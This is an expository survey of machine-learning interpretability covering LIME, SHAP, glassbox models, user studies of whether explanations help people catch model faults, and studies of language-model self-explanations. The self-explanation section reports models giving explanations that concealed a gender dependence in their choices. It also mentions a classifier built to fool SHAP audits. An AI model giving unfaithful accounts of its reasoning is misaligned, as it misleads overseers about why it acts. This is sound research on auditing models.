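| none | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The best-fitting linear model is 0.15 + 0.39 × (not) + 0.09 × (bad), where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. It gives 0.63 for the full phrase, a little below the true output. A user would see that "not" raised the score a lot and "bad" raised it slightly, but not that each word lowers the score when it appears alone.

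Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation, although LIME can measure how well its line fits the copies. They also mention a model that recognises old photographs by their sepia tint, which greying out regions could not reveal because the tint covers the whole image. Because LIME usually draws its copies at random, two runs can explain the same prediction differently. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that users should not overlook such sources of uncertainty.

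### How SHAP divides up a prediction

LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) replaced them with weights based on a principle from game theory. In the 1950s, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how players could fairly divide a joint payoff. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, treats the features as players and the prediction as the payoff.

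Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in a set S are known. If F is the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in the output when feature i joins the set. The first bracket averages these changes over all the orders in which the features could join.

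With two features there are two orders, so each gets a weight of one half. If we take the four outputs in the table as the values of v:

φ(not) = ½ (0.4 − 0.5) + ½ (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.25

φ(bad) = ½ (0.1 − 0.5) + ½ (0.7 − 0.4) = −0.05

The two values add up to 0.20, the difference between the starting value of 0.5 and the prediction of 0.7. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, and LIME's fit did not have it. They prove that Shapley values are the only additive explanation that has local accuracy and two other reasonable properties. One is that a missing feature gets no credit. The other is that a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination.

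LIME gives "bad" a small positive weight and SHAP gives it a small negative one, for the same model and the same phrase. Neither weight shows that "not" and "bad" interact. Alone, "not" lowers the score by 0.1 and "bad" lowers it by 0.4, so if their effects simply added up, the phrase would score 0. It scores 0.7, and SHAP adds half of the difference to each word's separate effect.

The exact calculation needs v for every possible set of features. The 46 findings in the pneumonia data form about 70 trillion sets, so in practice SHAP programs estimate the values, often by assuming that the features are independent. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that a program that varies features independently can feed the model combinations that never occur in reality, and the model's behaviour on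 those inputs then affects the explanation. They cite researchers who exploited this by building a model that discriminated illegally against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial inputs, so that its SHAP explanations looked fair.

Estimating v from realistic combinations avoids that problem but makes the values depend on redundant features. Suppose a developer adds a third feature to our example that is always identical to "bad", without changing any prediction. By Kumar and colleagues' formula, the value of "not" rises from 0.25 to 0.37, and the two copies of "bad" get −0.08 each. Two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore report different numbers, depending on how many overlapping columns the auditor includes.

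### The wolves in the snow

A flawed explanation may still expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this by deliberately training a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It predicted "wolf" whenever the background was snowy or light at the bottom.

Twenty-seven graduate students saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, and the two errors were a wolf photographed without snow and a husky photographed with it. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

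| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is evidence that an explanation can reveal a fault, but the conditions were favourable. The students had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, snow is easy to see, and the researchers had included the two photographs that exposed the fault. Nearly half the students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. The students never saw a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether LIME would have made them distrust one as well.

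Another of their experiments came closer to a full audit, because people both noticed a fault and helped correct it. Two classifiers sorted internet posts into Christianity and atheism. The one that scored higher on the usual test, 94.0% against 88.6%, relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting" in the message headers. On real websites it was right only 57.3% of the time, against 69.0% for the other. People recruited online, who were not experts in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier after seeing explanations. Others marked words for the researchers to delete from the worse one. After three rounds, with under 11 minutes of human work for each finished classifier, the retrained versions did much better on the websites. No group saw only the posts, so it is hard to say how much the explanations helped.

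### A cue that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, in which the auditor doesn't know what to look for. They added a hospital's tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty, and a model trained to estimate bone age learned to use the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the researchers repeated the work with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to an image changed its answer more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10%.

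They examined three kinds of explanation. Heat maps show which parts of an image affected the answer. A method called TCAV measures how much a named concept, such as stripes, affects the model's answer, so someone has to choose the concept first. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected a prediction.

Both the heat maps and TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew about them and tested for them. Neither worked well for the blur, even when the researchers tested for it. The heat maps also raised false alarms by highlighting the tag in models that ignored it. This is likely because, as Rudin suggests, such maps tend to pick out edges whatever the model is doing. She shows two maps of a dog, one with the evidence that it is a husky and one with the evidence that it is a flute, and they look nearly the same.

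Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a model before. The researchers told some participants about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, told |
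|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the people who used TCAV and knew about possible cues rejected the faulty model. The paper concludes that none of the methods worked for people who had not been told about possible cues, which is true if the aim is to stop a faulty model. But these people's median rating of the faulty model was 3 with heat maps or TCAV, compared with 4 for both models without explanations. An auditor who hesitates might look for the reason, though the study did not give participants the chance.

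Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain the information, but often in a form people can't perceive. They trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models for each cue, then trained a separate program to identify from an explanation whether the model was faulty or normal. On models it had not been trained on, the program was right 71% to 89% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But it had learned from dozens of models with the same cue it had to detect, which an auditor would not have for an unsuspected cue.

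Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, took the most pessimistic view. People tend to defer to algorithms and accept wrong explanations, data scientists over-rely on SHAP, and the explanations themselves are unstable. Galinkin therefore concludes that a human in the loop is only a "security blanket". This conclusion goes further than the evidence, since the students did find the snow. But the evidence for post-hoc explanations is strongest when the auditor already has a good idea of what might be wrong, whereas interpretability was supposed to help most with faults nobody had thought of.

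### Rudin's case for glassbox models

Rudin argues that when the stakes are high, people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time, she reasons, is wrong 10% of the time. Because people can't tell when it is wrong, she concludes that they can't trust the explanation or the model.

An explanation can predict a model's output well and still be wrong about how the model works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that gave the Florida dataset its name and that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. As with the GAM's flat race curve, that would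 not make the scores fair, but there would be no race term for a reformer to remove.

Secrecy also causes ordinary mistakes. COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current crime into account, and some judges may not know that they have to allow for it themselves. The score also uses more than 130 items of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, well over half of all defendants will have at least one error in their file.

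Rudin denies that courts gain any accuracy in return. On data from Broward County, a glassbox model of three rules did about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three

She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a weaker alternative, she suggests requiring companies to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task.

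Rudin's 90% argument is more convincing for someone who uses a model to make decisions than for someone who audits it. A judge deciding one defendant's case cannot tell whether the explanation is among the 10% that are wrong. An auditor can treat the explanation as a lead and check it. Rudin relies on this when she discusses a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, which revealed the type of scanner. She writes that an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed the problem. The experiments with the hospital tag suggest that an explanation might well have missed it.

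Weld and Bansal's reply relies on this kind of checking. They propose interactive explanations, in which people can ask for more detail, ask why the model did not give some other answer, or change the input and try again. In their imagined example, a model labels a photograph as a fish, and LIME highlights the sea anemones in the background. The user asks which training images mattered most, sees clownfish among anemones, then erases the background and runs the model again. The explanation's fidelity does not matter in that last step, because the user is testing the model itself. But the user would not have thought of this test if LIME had missed the anemones.

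The other reply is that some tasks have no accurate glassbox model. Rudin reported in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but she had worked on electricity grids, health records, criminal justice and credit, where data mostly come in tables of meaningful features. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, and hopes to build some interpretability into such networks. Weld and Bansal think that with thousands or millions of features, post-hoc explanation may be the only option. The two sides partly agree, because Rudin's proposed law would not apply to a task that no glassbox model can do as well.

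### Using a GAM to check SHAP

Enouen and Liu provide a way to tell which situation a developer is in. They start from the flaw shown by the "not bad" example. SHAP divides the effect of every interaction equally among the features involved, so nobody can recover the interaction from the SHAP values. They prove that SHAP fully explains a model only if its features do not interact.

A developer can therefore test whether to trust SHAP by training a GAM on the same data as the black box. If the GAM is equally accurate, interactions probably matter little, and people can generally trust SHAP on that dataset. If the GAM is clearly less accurate, they should be wary.

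| Task | Measure | Neural network | Plain GAM | GAM with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for shared bicycles | Variation left unexplained | 6.59% | 17.4% | 6.23% |
| Type of tree cover | Accuracy | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species | Accuracy | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

SHAP fails the test on all three. For bicycles, it misses the interaction between the hour and the type of day. People commute at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday but not on a Sunday, and a SHAP value for "8 a.m." blends the two patterns.

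For bicycles and tree cover, a GAM with a few interaction terms did slightly better than the neural network, which supports Rudin. The developer could use that GAM and would not need SHAP. The same is true for any dataset that passes the test, since a plain GAM is then as accurate as the black box. The results on photographs support her critics, because no GAM came close to the network, even on the easier task of naming one of 37 bird families, where the plain GAM scored 53.7% and the network 81.8%. SHAP is therefore least reliable on the kind of data where people most need an explanation.

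A poor result on this test may only mean that the developer trained the GAM badly. A good result is not conclusive either, because SHAP can mislead even about a model that has the form of a GAM when features are correlated, and because two models with the same accuracy can reach their answers differently. Enouen and Liu suggest a stricter version that deals with the second problem by requiring the GAM to reproduce the black box's predictions.

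### Language models that explain themselves

LIME and SHAP date from a time when a typical model sorted things into categories. Users of a large language model can ask it for its reasons, and it will write a fluent explanation, but that explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful". Asking for an explanation can change the answer, and repeating the question to the same model can change both the answer and the reasons. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit self-explanations. One common test changes a word in the input and, if the answer changes too, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. A model could do well on this test by mentioning everything. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025), which covers 75 models, therefore introduces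 a score that accounts for how concise the explanations are.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer to predict what the model will do next, which is close to what Weld and Bansal mean by intelligibility. A language model reads, say, a short description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer for a real patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

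(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 77% with it, the score is 0.07 / 0.30, or about 23%.

Across 18 models, including leading ones at the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and 7,000 pairs of questions, the scores ranged from 11% to 37%. Every model's explanations helped, and they helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that a language model has some information about its own reasons that an outside observer lacks. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found that both human participants and language models predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions better after reading its explanations. Among the models making predictions, accuracy rose by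 about 0.30 for a weaker one and 0.15 for a stronger one, which had less room to improve.

Even the best explanations in Mayne and colleagues' study left almost two-thirds of the observer models' errors uncorrected, and some made their predictions worse. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model that gave them, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that with equal numbers on both sides it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The first explanation had given readers no reason to suspect that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

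When models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were most often misleading if the two people differed in education or occupation, and no more often than usual if they differed in sex or race. Mayne and colleagues infer that the models mostly have trouble describing complicated reasoning and are not trying to hide a bias. Larger models gave more faithful explanations in the open Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among commercial models, so scale alone may not solve the problem.

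Training might make a model's self-explanations more faithful. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that it generally did so on simple classification tasks. Nobody has a collection of explanations known to be faithful, so the researchers built their training examples with an attribution method, a post-hoc technique similar to LIME and SHAP. A model trained on these examples may also learn the method's mistakes.

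## Does seeing how a model works help people catch its mistakes?

A GAM or a linear formula is its own complete description, so its readers don't face the fidelity problems of LIME and SHAP. They still have to read it correctly and notice its faults. Researchers long assumed that they would. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained in 2017 that evaluations of interpretability mostly relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Experiments since then have found that people often miss a model's faults even after reading it.

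### How researchers measure understanding

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations of interpretability into three levels. Application-grounded evaluation tests experts on their real work, for example by checking whether doctors make better diagnoses with an explanation. It gives the most direct evidence but is the most expensive. Human-grounded evaluation uses simplified tasks that lay people can often do. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a stand-in for clarity, such as the number of terms in a model. It makes most sense once experiments with people have validated the stand-in.

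Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest two tests of understanding for simplified tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input, which measures simulatability. In counterfactual simulation, a person says what to change in an input to get a different output, though later researchers usually make the change themselves and ask people to predict the result.

A score on such a test means little without a comparison, because people can often guess what a model will do. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, therefore define the value of an explanation as a difference:

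explanation utility = P(correct prediction, with explanation) − P(correct prediction, without)

debugging utility = P(error fixed, with explanation) − P(error fixed, without)

If people predict a model correctly 60% of the time without an explanation and 70% with it, the explanation utility is 10 percentage points. Debugging utility is closer to what an auditor needs, because an error counts as fixed only after someone has read the model, noticed the fault and repaired it. According to the survey, an explanation may be clear to an interpretability researcher and opaque to a doctor, or the reverse, so the result depends on whom the experimenters recruit.

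### One pricing formula, shown in four ways

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The participants estimated apartment prices on the Upper West Side of New York with help from a linear model.

Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and its distance from the subway. Some participants had a model that used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one that used all eight facts. Within each group, half saw the model's coefficients (its weights) and half saw a black box. The researchers chose apartments for which the two models made the same prediction after rounding, with one exception described below. Any difference in behaviour between these four groups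 therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model. A fifth group had no model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then worked through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated three errors:

| Measure | Difference between |
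|---|---|
| Simulation error | the model's prediction and the person's guess of it |
| Deviation | the model's prediction and the person's own estimate |
| Prediction error | the actual price and the person's own estimate |

Suppose someone guesses that the model will value an apartment at $900,000, learns that it predicts $1.1 million, and then gives their own estimate of $1 million. If the apartment sold for $1.05 million, their simulation error is $200,000, their deviation is $100,000 and their prediction error is $50,000.

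The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Apartment 11 was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. Both models predicted too high a price for it, though their predictions differed. Apartment 12 was made up and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model also added $1,000 per square foot, so it valued this apartment at $638,000 more than a 788-square-foot one with a single bathroom (2 × 350,000 − 62 × 1,000).

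People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, as the researchers expected. But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did, although doing so would have helped. On the ten ordinary apartments, participants with a model were more accurate than those without one, but less accurate than the model alone.

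On apartment 12, people who saw the model's coefficients deviated less from its inflated prediction than people with a black box. On apartment 11, the two groups deviated by similar amounts, but those who saw the coefficients ended up further from the actual price, and people with no model came closest to it.

The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York's prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The results were nearly the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst on all three measures. The researchers looked for this last pattern only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the results of their planned tests.

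### Why the formula got in the way

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two reasons. One is information overload, meaning that people busy with the coefficients failed to notice the odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the formula worked out the inflated price and still had it on the screen when they made their own estimate. Those with a black box guessed a lower price because they wrongly assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, and this gave them a better starting point for their own estimate.

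In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model. They then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is how far a person moved towards the model as a share of the original gap:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

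Weight of advice measures how far people move from their own estimate toward the model's. Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees the model predict $1.2 million and revises to $1 million has moved halfway, so the weight is 0.5. Weight of advice did not differ significantly between the clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box. The earlier difference on the trap apartments also disappeared, and people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's errors about as well as the others did.

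Predicting first may have made people look carefully at each apartment. It also meant that they revised their own estimate instead of starting from a guess about the model, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also compared it with earlier experiments that differed in other ways, such as the amount of practice.

The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested overload more directly. Participants did not have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no such guess to anchor on. Half of them saw a red warning that the trap apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among those who saw no warning, people shown the coefficients again corrected the model less, so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. The warning led people to depart further from the inflated predictions, and seeing the coefficients then made no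 significant difference.

This fits the overload account but doesn't prove it. The warning also asked people to consider the unusual layout in their predictions. Someone who had noticed the third bathroom but trusted the formula to price it properly might have changed their estimate only because of that request.

Both changes removed the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients, but neither made seeing them an advantage. The researchers suggest that software could warn users about unusual cases and hide a model's internals until someone asks for them. Such warnings would work only for inputs that look unusual. They would have done little about the asthma rule, because a pneumonia patient with asthma is not a rare case.

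### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

Lay people pricing apartments may lack the training to use a formula. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori, Caruana and colleagues (2020) tested people who build models for a living. They first interviewed six data scientists about problems in their work, then planted examples of these problems in a dataset on Americans' incomes from the 1994 census.

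For instance, they changed the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes to 38, the average age in the data. Programmers often fill in missing values with the average. Changing the ages made the model learn that 38-year-olds were especially likely to earn a lot, so its predictions spiked at that age.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company then explored the data and a trained model. Six had the graphs of a GAM, and five had SHAP charts explaining a black-box model.

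| Problem | What participants could notice | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values filled in | A spike at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Data out of date | The model learned from 1994 incomes | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two columns for education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Working hours in four broad groups | 3 of 11 |
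| Too little evidence | Only 20 errors from which to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

According to the paper, people found an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the marking was generous. The researchers asked a question about each problem and gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or a request for more tests. Nearly everyone noticed the age of the data, which could be noticed without reading a graph.

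Participants nevertheless rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the spike at 38 and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This person read the graph correctly and saw the fault, but treated the graph as evidence about incomes instead of a reason to doubt the model. Others trusted the tools because they were popular.

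Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. They randomly assigned each person to see either GAM graphs or SHAP charts, in either a normal or a scrambled version. In the scrambled version, they rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to matter most.

People with GAM graphs answered questions about what the charts showed more accurately than people with SHAP charts, and found the work less demanding. This supports Rudin's preference for glassbox models, although the two tools also draw their charts differently. Few people in any group understood the charts in depth. About 6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in a chart of a single prediction, and about 2% could for the other charts. Roughly half described the scores incorrectly, often because they mistook them for the model's predictions.

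Scrambling the charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users were more sceptical of scrambled charts than SHAP users were. But it made no significant difference to how ready people thought the model was for deployment, or to how many of them voiced a suspicion. About two-thirds rated the model as more ready than not, and many relied on the performance figures or their own intuition. Slight doubts like these would not protect anyone in an audit if the auditor still approved the model.

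Experience helped somewhat. People who had worked with machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and gave lower ratings for deployment. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and the link between experience and deployment ratings was weak (a correlation of −0.27, where −1 would be perfect).

### Doing the work without the tools

Everyone in the 2020 study had a tool, so it could not show whether the tools helped. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) added a comparison group that used an ordinary programming notebook without ready-made explanations. The other groups had GAM graphs, SHAP charts, or one of two interactive tools that let people change an input and see the effect. The 119 participants, all machine-learning practitioners, were asked five multiple-choice questions about the same income data and a model trained on it,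 such as at which ages people were most likely to have a high income.

| Group | Correct answers | Minutes spent on the questions |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| GAM graphs | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard (GAM) | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Google's What-If Tool (SHAP) | 41.7% | 4.6 |

People with tools did hardly better than chance. Two of the five options in each question counted as correct, so random guessing would score 40%. Some of the wrong options were tempting, so a careless reader could score lower than that.

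The researchers attribute this to "satisficing", an economics term for settling on the first option that seems good enough. People see a plausible answer in a clear chart at once and stop looking. The researchers had hoped interactive tools would make people think harder, as Weld and Bansal also propose. People found these tools took more effort than the plain charts, but their answers were no more accurate, and several complained about the clutter.

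The comparison group could write code to draw similar graphs and received hints about some of the software they needed. So the experiment compared explanations already on the screen with ones that people had to produce themselves. The group given the charts also spent about 15 minutes longer on the questions, which may account for much of its lead. An auditor who uses the same charts but takes more time might do better than these participants.

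### Predicting a model before and after an explanation

A researcher can measure what an explanation adds to someone's understanding by testing the same person before and after they see it. Hase and Bansal (2020) did this in *Evaluating Explainable AI* with 32 undergraduates who had taken a computer science or statistics course. They used one neural network that judged whether film reviews were positive and another that predicted incomes from a table of personal details.

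In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for those new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's output, and predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input, first without explanations and then with them.

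Two precautions made these tests stricter than earlier ones. An explanation often reveals the prediction it explains, so the researchers never asked students to predict an output they had just seen explained. The model was also wrong on half the inputs, so a student could not score well just by judging the review correctly and assuming the model would do the same.

The experiment covered LIME and three other methods. Anchor finds a short rule that makes the model's prediction very likely. The decision-boundary method alters the input step by step until the prediction flips. The prototype method uses a neural network that classifies an input by its similarity to known examples, and shows the closest one. A fifth group saw a combination of all four. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns combine both tests and the last two combine both kinds of data,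 so each answer counts once in each pair of columns.

| Method | Film reviews | Income table | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant. Even these are imprecise, since the true gain from LIME on the income table could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, about one would look significant by chance if no method worked. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that the experiment was too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

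One of the study's examples shows how a correct explanation can fail to help. The model judged this review positive: "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events." Anchor's explanation was the single word "bittersweet", meaning that the model very probably judges a review positive if it contains that word. An altered version of the review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words, and the model judged it negative. The explanation did not cover reviews without the word "bittersweet", so it could not help anyone predict the new verdict.

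The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The researchers found no evidence that students predicted the model's outputs better when they gave higher ratings. The combination was among the best-rated methods but produced no clear improvement. A developer who asks users whether an explanation is clear may therefore learn little about whether they understand the model.

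### Placebos and newer experiments

*Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested whether the advantage of short, simple models carried over to a related task. The researchers showed 796 people on Mechanical Turk explanations of two models that predicted Airbnb prices, and asked which model would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles, and both were tested on New York listings. Some participants got a placebo, a chart of random numbers that looked like an explanation.

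People with SHAP charts picked the better model 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for people with the placebo and the 50% expected from guessing. People with the placebo may have done better than guessing by choosing the model with the smaller error on the example shown. The number of features in the charts, which ranged from 1 to 19, had no detectable effect. Fewer features made the apartment model easier to simulate, but that does not mean that fewer features help people judge which of two models is better.

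Some newer experiments have favourable results. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who could see inside a model made an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for those who could not, but this difference of about 6% was not statistically significant. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports that people working with a model of Dutch house prices benefited from counterfactual explanations, which described how a house would have to differ for the model to value it at 50,000 less.

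The clearest success comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw a model's answers with explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw the answers alone. They accepted 89.2% of the model's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both rates were the highest of any group.

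A written explanation of an LSAT answer is an argument about the question, unlike the coefficients in the apartment study, which described a model. A reader can check each step of the argument against the text without knowing how the model reached its answer. The LSAT result is therefore good evidence that explanations can help people check answers, but weaker evidence that seeing inside a model helps them do so.

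Other studies point to the same weaknesses. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) began as a study of how the design of explanations affects trust, but when the researchers analysed their data, they realised they had wrongly assumed that participants would read all the explanations in detail. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested explanations padded with superfluous content on 83 people and reports that the padding led to unjustified support for a discriminatory model.

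Researchers increasingly replace the human participants with language models, which are cheaper. The results so far conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers helped other models predict those answers. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from ordinary models did not help any of the five observer models. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific and confident but often wrong. The studies used different tasks, which may explain the conflict. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) adds that a language model can make its prediction without using the explanation, and then its score does not measure the explanation's quality. Hong and Roth tested people as well as language models.

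### From crowd workers to auditors

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend simplified tasks with lay people for general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under time pressure. Information overload is one such general finding. It probably applies to experts to some degree, since practitioners also settled for the first plausible reading of a chart.

Participants in the apartment experiments priced apartments one at a time for a flat fee of between $1 and $2.50. They were not asked to audit the model, for example by judging whether $350,000 per bathroom was a sensible rule.

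Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write that they saw from the model's coefficients that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed the trap apartments around this. They add that this would have been harder with a black box. They had therefore found the fault in apartment 12 by reading the same formula that later distracted people from it. Much like an auditor, they knew the model well, were looking for a weakness and could examine the formula without also having to estimate a price. This is an anecdote with no comparison group, but it suggests that the same display can hinder a user and help an auditor.

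Artificial tasks can also make an audit look easier than it is. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study answered a question about each planted problem, so they knew where to look. An auditor of the hospital readmission model would have to find the suspicious graph among 4,456 terms. The task was also unrealistically hard in other ways, because most participants did not know the income data, and they could not ask the people who had prepared it why so many high earners were 38.

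Professional training doesn't ensure that someone will catch a model's mistakes either, because different mistakes require different knowledge. A data scientist should recognise a spike at the average age as a sign that missing values were filled in, but only a doctor would know whether a dip in risk at a certain blood pressure is plausible. Neither the apartment experiments nor the studies of data scientists tested people on a subject in which they were experts.

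No participant in Poursabzi-Sangdeh's or Kaur's experiments repaired a model. A more convincing experiment would give domain experts a model from their own field, show its internals to a randomly chosen half of them, and count the faults each half repaired.

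## Do explanations make people and AI decide better together?

An explanation might help a doctor or loan officer tell a model's good advice from its bad. But in many experiments, explanations have made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong.

### How a team can beat the person and still lose to the AI

A person and an AI achieve complementary performance if they do better together than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, argue that human-AI teams should aim for this, because otherwise a developer who cares about accuracy could use whichever is better alone. Teams can fall short by following the AI when it is wrong (over-reliance) or rejecting its advice when it is right (under-reliance).

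Suppose that a loan officer has to predict whether each of 100 borrowers will repay. Alone, the officer would be right about 60 of them, and the AI would be right about 80. The officer sees the AI's predictions and makes the final decisions (all the numbers are invented):

| | Officer follows the AI | Officer overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 72 right | 8 wrong (under-reliance) |
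| AI wrong (20 cases) | 16 wrong (over-reliance) | 4 right |

The team gets 72 + 4 = 76 cases right, which is 16 more than the officer alone. It gets four fewer right than the AI alone, because the officer corrected four of the AI's mistakes but overruled eight of its right answers. A team does better than its AI alone only if the person corrects more wrong answers than they overrule right ones.

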